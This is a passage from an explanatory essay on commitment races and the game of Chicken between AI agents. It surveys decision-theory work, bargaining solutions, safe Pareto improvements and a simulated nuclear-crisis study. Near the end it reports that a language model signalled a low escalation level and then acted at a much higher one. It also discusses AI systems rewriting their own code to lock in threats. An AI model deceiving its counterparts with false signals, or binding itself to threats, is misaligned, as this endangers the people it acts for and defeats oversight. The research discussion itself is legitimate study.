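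The hierarchy works when one agent is exactly one step above the other. Two identical agents in the second row both commit to going straight, and crash. If each instead tries to work out the other's step and go one higher, neither ever finishes. The number of possible policies also grows very quickly. Schelling considers a game with three moves each, in which one player may first commit to a move and the other may then commit to a way of replying. A table of all the complete plans for this game has more than 10¹⁰⁰ columns.

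An agent may also wrongly think it is moving first. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) considers two rational players who each expect the other to work out the correct theory of how to play. If the agent learns that it is going to drive straight on, it can infer that the other driver expects this. But it cannot infer that if it were to drive straight on, she *would* expect it to. If the correct theory says to swerve, she expects the agent to swerve, and driving straight on would surprise her. If both drivers confuse these two claims, each drives straight on expecting the other to swerve, and both die.

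Gibbard compares this to a man who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by stating the total. He is good at sums, so if he is going to answer $130, the total is presumably $130, but choosing that answer can't make him richer. The agent can make its opponent expect it to go straight only if she observes its commitment, or reads its policy, before she chooses.

### The race to commit

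Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent threatens anyone likely to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself. It therefore wants to commit before it learns what others have committed to. "Before" refers to the order in which the agent learns and decides, not clock time. An agent that first thinks carefully about its opponent may discover that she has already committed, and then yield. Kokotajlo points out that all agents would benefit from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

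With the payoffs above, committing blindly is worthwhile if the other driver is more than 90 per cent likely to see the commitment and swerve. If two agents are each 95 per cent sure that the other will do so, each expects to gain 0.45 points by committing, so both commit and they crash.

Agents can end up in conflict even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Years later they meet and end up at war.

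The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be far apart. Suppose a deal can give systems A and B up to 10 points each. B can have all 10 as long as A takes no more than 5, and each further point for A reduces B's score by 2. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.67. If each system insists on the solution that favours it, A demands 6.67 and B demands 10, and no deal can meet both demands.

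Kokotajlo isn't sure this is a big problem, but thinks AI systems may be more exposed to it than people because they could make binding commitments by changing their own code.

### Making commitment unprofitable

One remedy is for the agent to refuse to reward opponents for committing. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and the agent considers $5 fair. If the other player demands $6, the agent can accept slightly less than five times in six, so that she averages less than $5. In Chicken, the agent can go straight slightly more than one time in eleven against an opponent who has committed to going straight, so that she averages less than 0, the payoff if both swerved.

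When this policy fails to deter an opponent and she commits anyway, the agent averages about −1.8 instead of −1. If every opponent would otherwise commit, the policy is worthwhile only if it deters more than 45 per cent of them.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, another forum post, argues that this remedy solves the whole problem only if either nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy or the opponent chooses her policy as a best reply to the agent's. The first assumption is doubtful because agents may have learned to bargain against different opponents, and may have to commit before they are very capable. The second is hard to rely on because the agent itself refuses to adapt to the opponent's policy, for fear of exploitation, and she may refuse for the same reason.

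A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* suggested that the agent could go straight against opponents who became stubborn in order to exploit it, and swerve for those who were always stubborn. The commenter argued that crashing into a "madman that used to be smart" removes the reason to become one. The agent would have to tell the two kinds apart, and a strategic opponent has a strong reason to hide her past. Another commenter replied that he would still go straight against the suggested program, because it would simulate him, find that he wasn't going to swerve, and swerve itself.

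*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* quotes a procedure that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for agents with different ideas of fairness. Each agent starts from the deal it considers fair and adds a series of fallback offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent. In the example above, if the offers reduce the other agent's payoff by only a tiny amount, A and B settle on about 5 points for A and 6.67 for B. Each gets roughly the share that the other considers fair for it. Neither can gain by adopting a more self-serving idea of fairness, since that only reduces what the other gets.

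But both agents have to agree to the procedure. An agent that is confident its opponent will back down may refuse, because removing the risk of a damaging fight would encourage the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

### Choosing a policy before looking

The updateless agents that refused to pay the blackmailer choose their policies without considering what they have observed. In Chicken, such an agent can commit to going straight, and any opponent who only responds to what she sees will swerve.

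In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, abramdemski argues that this advantage disappears when two updateless agents meet. Each in effect writes its decision on a slip of paper without seeing the other's, so they are playing simultaneous Chicken again. Both want to choose early, which leaves them less time to think, even though choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing an act. They also don't use the experience of past play that helps other agents settle on an equilibrium. They might still coordinate if they started with the same beliefs, but agents that ignore what they have learned have no particular reason to start with the same beliefs.

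*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that agents could resist pressure by not simulating each other until they had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the scheme can keep a small overlap between two demands from causing a disaster.

### Conditional commitments

A commitment can also depend on the other player's commitment, as FairBot's commitment to cooperate does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that agents can make such commitments only by revealing their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

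Agents that can read each other's code can still fail to reach a deal if they want different ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two such AI assistants that must agree on a time for a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 gives the first principal 3 points and the second 1, slot 2 gives the first 1 and the second 3, slot 3 gives each 1, and no meeting gives each 0. Each principal expects the other's program to demand its favourite slot but yield to a program that never yields. Both therefore submit programs that never yield, and the meeting doesn't happen.

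DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. If the programs would clash, but both name the same outcome that is better for both, they switch to it. Here they could switch to slot 3. An outcome is efficient if no other is better for one player without being worse for the other. Under certain assumptions, including that nobody punishes a willingness to renegotiate, each player is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which in Chicken is −1 instead of −10.

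But making a crash less severe can change how people drive. If each driver lost only 1 point in a crash, going straight would never be worse than swerving. Both might then always go straight and get −1 each, worse than the −0.1 they average in the mixed equilibrium when crashes are more severe.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by changing every payoff in proportion. In their version of Chicken, the second player has an extra move, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and herself 0. It is always worse for her than swerving, so she would normally never use it. Before playing, the two make a binding agreement to choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper and then carry out the result as follows:

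| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays her 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays her 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays her 4 |

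Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so daring is still worthwhile only if the other player is more than 5/6 likely to swerve, and neither player has a reason to change strategy. They can accept the agreement even if each expects to win. The agreement does not settle who gives way, and two stubborn players still crash 42 per cent of the time. It also requires them to play the paper game exactly as they would have played the original.

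This is impossible in Chicken without the extra move. The two outcomes where one driver gives way are already efficient, so their payoffs must stay the same, and a proportional change that keeps two different payoffs fixed keeps all of them fixed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can get around this by selling an outsider a contract that depends on the result. Under mild assumptions, that works in essentially any game where the players' total payoff varies.

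### Language models that predict each other

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents that learn to predict each other's next move, and reply optimally, eventually play close to some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In Chicken, this could be the equilibrium where one of them always gives way. The agents also need time to learn, which they don't get in a single game that could end in a crash.

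*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three language models forecast each other's actions in simulated nuclear crises. Each action had a value on an escalation ladder, such as 175 for nuclear posturing and 850 for a strategic nuclear threat. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some surprises were much larger than these averages. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude signalled 175 and then acted at 850.

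GPT-5.2 also systematically underestimated aggression, which would lose it points in Chicken. Suppose an opponent goes straight 15 per cent of the time, but the agent estimates 5 per cent. The agent goes straight, expecting to gain 0.45 points, and loses 0.65 on average. It would have lost only 0.15 by swerving.
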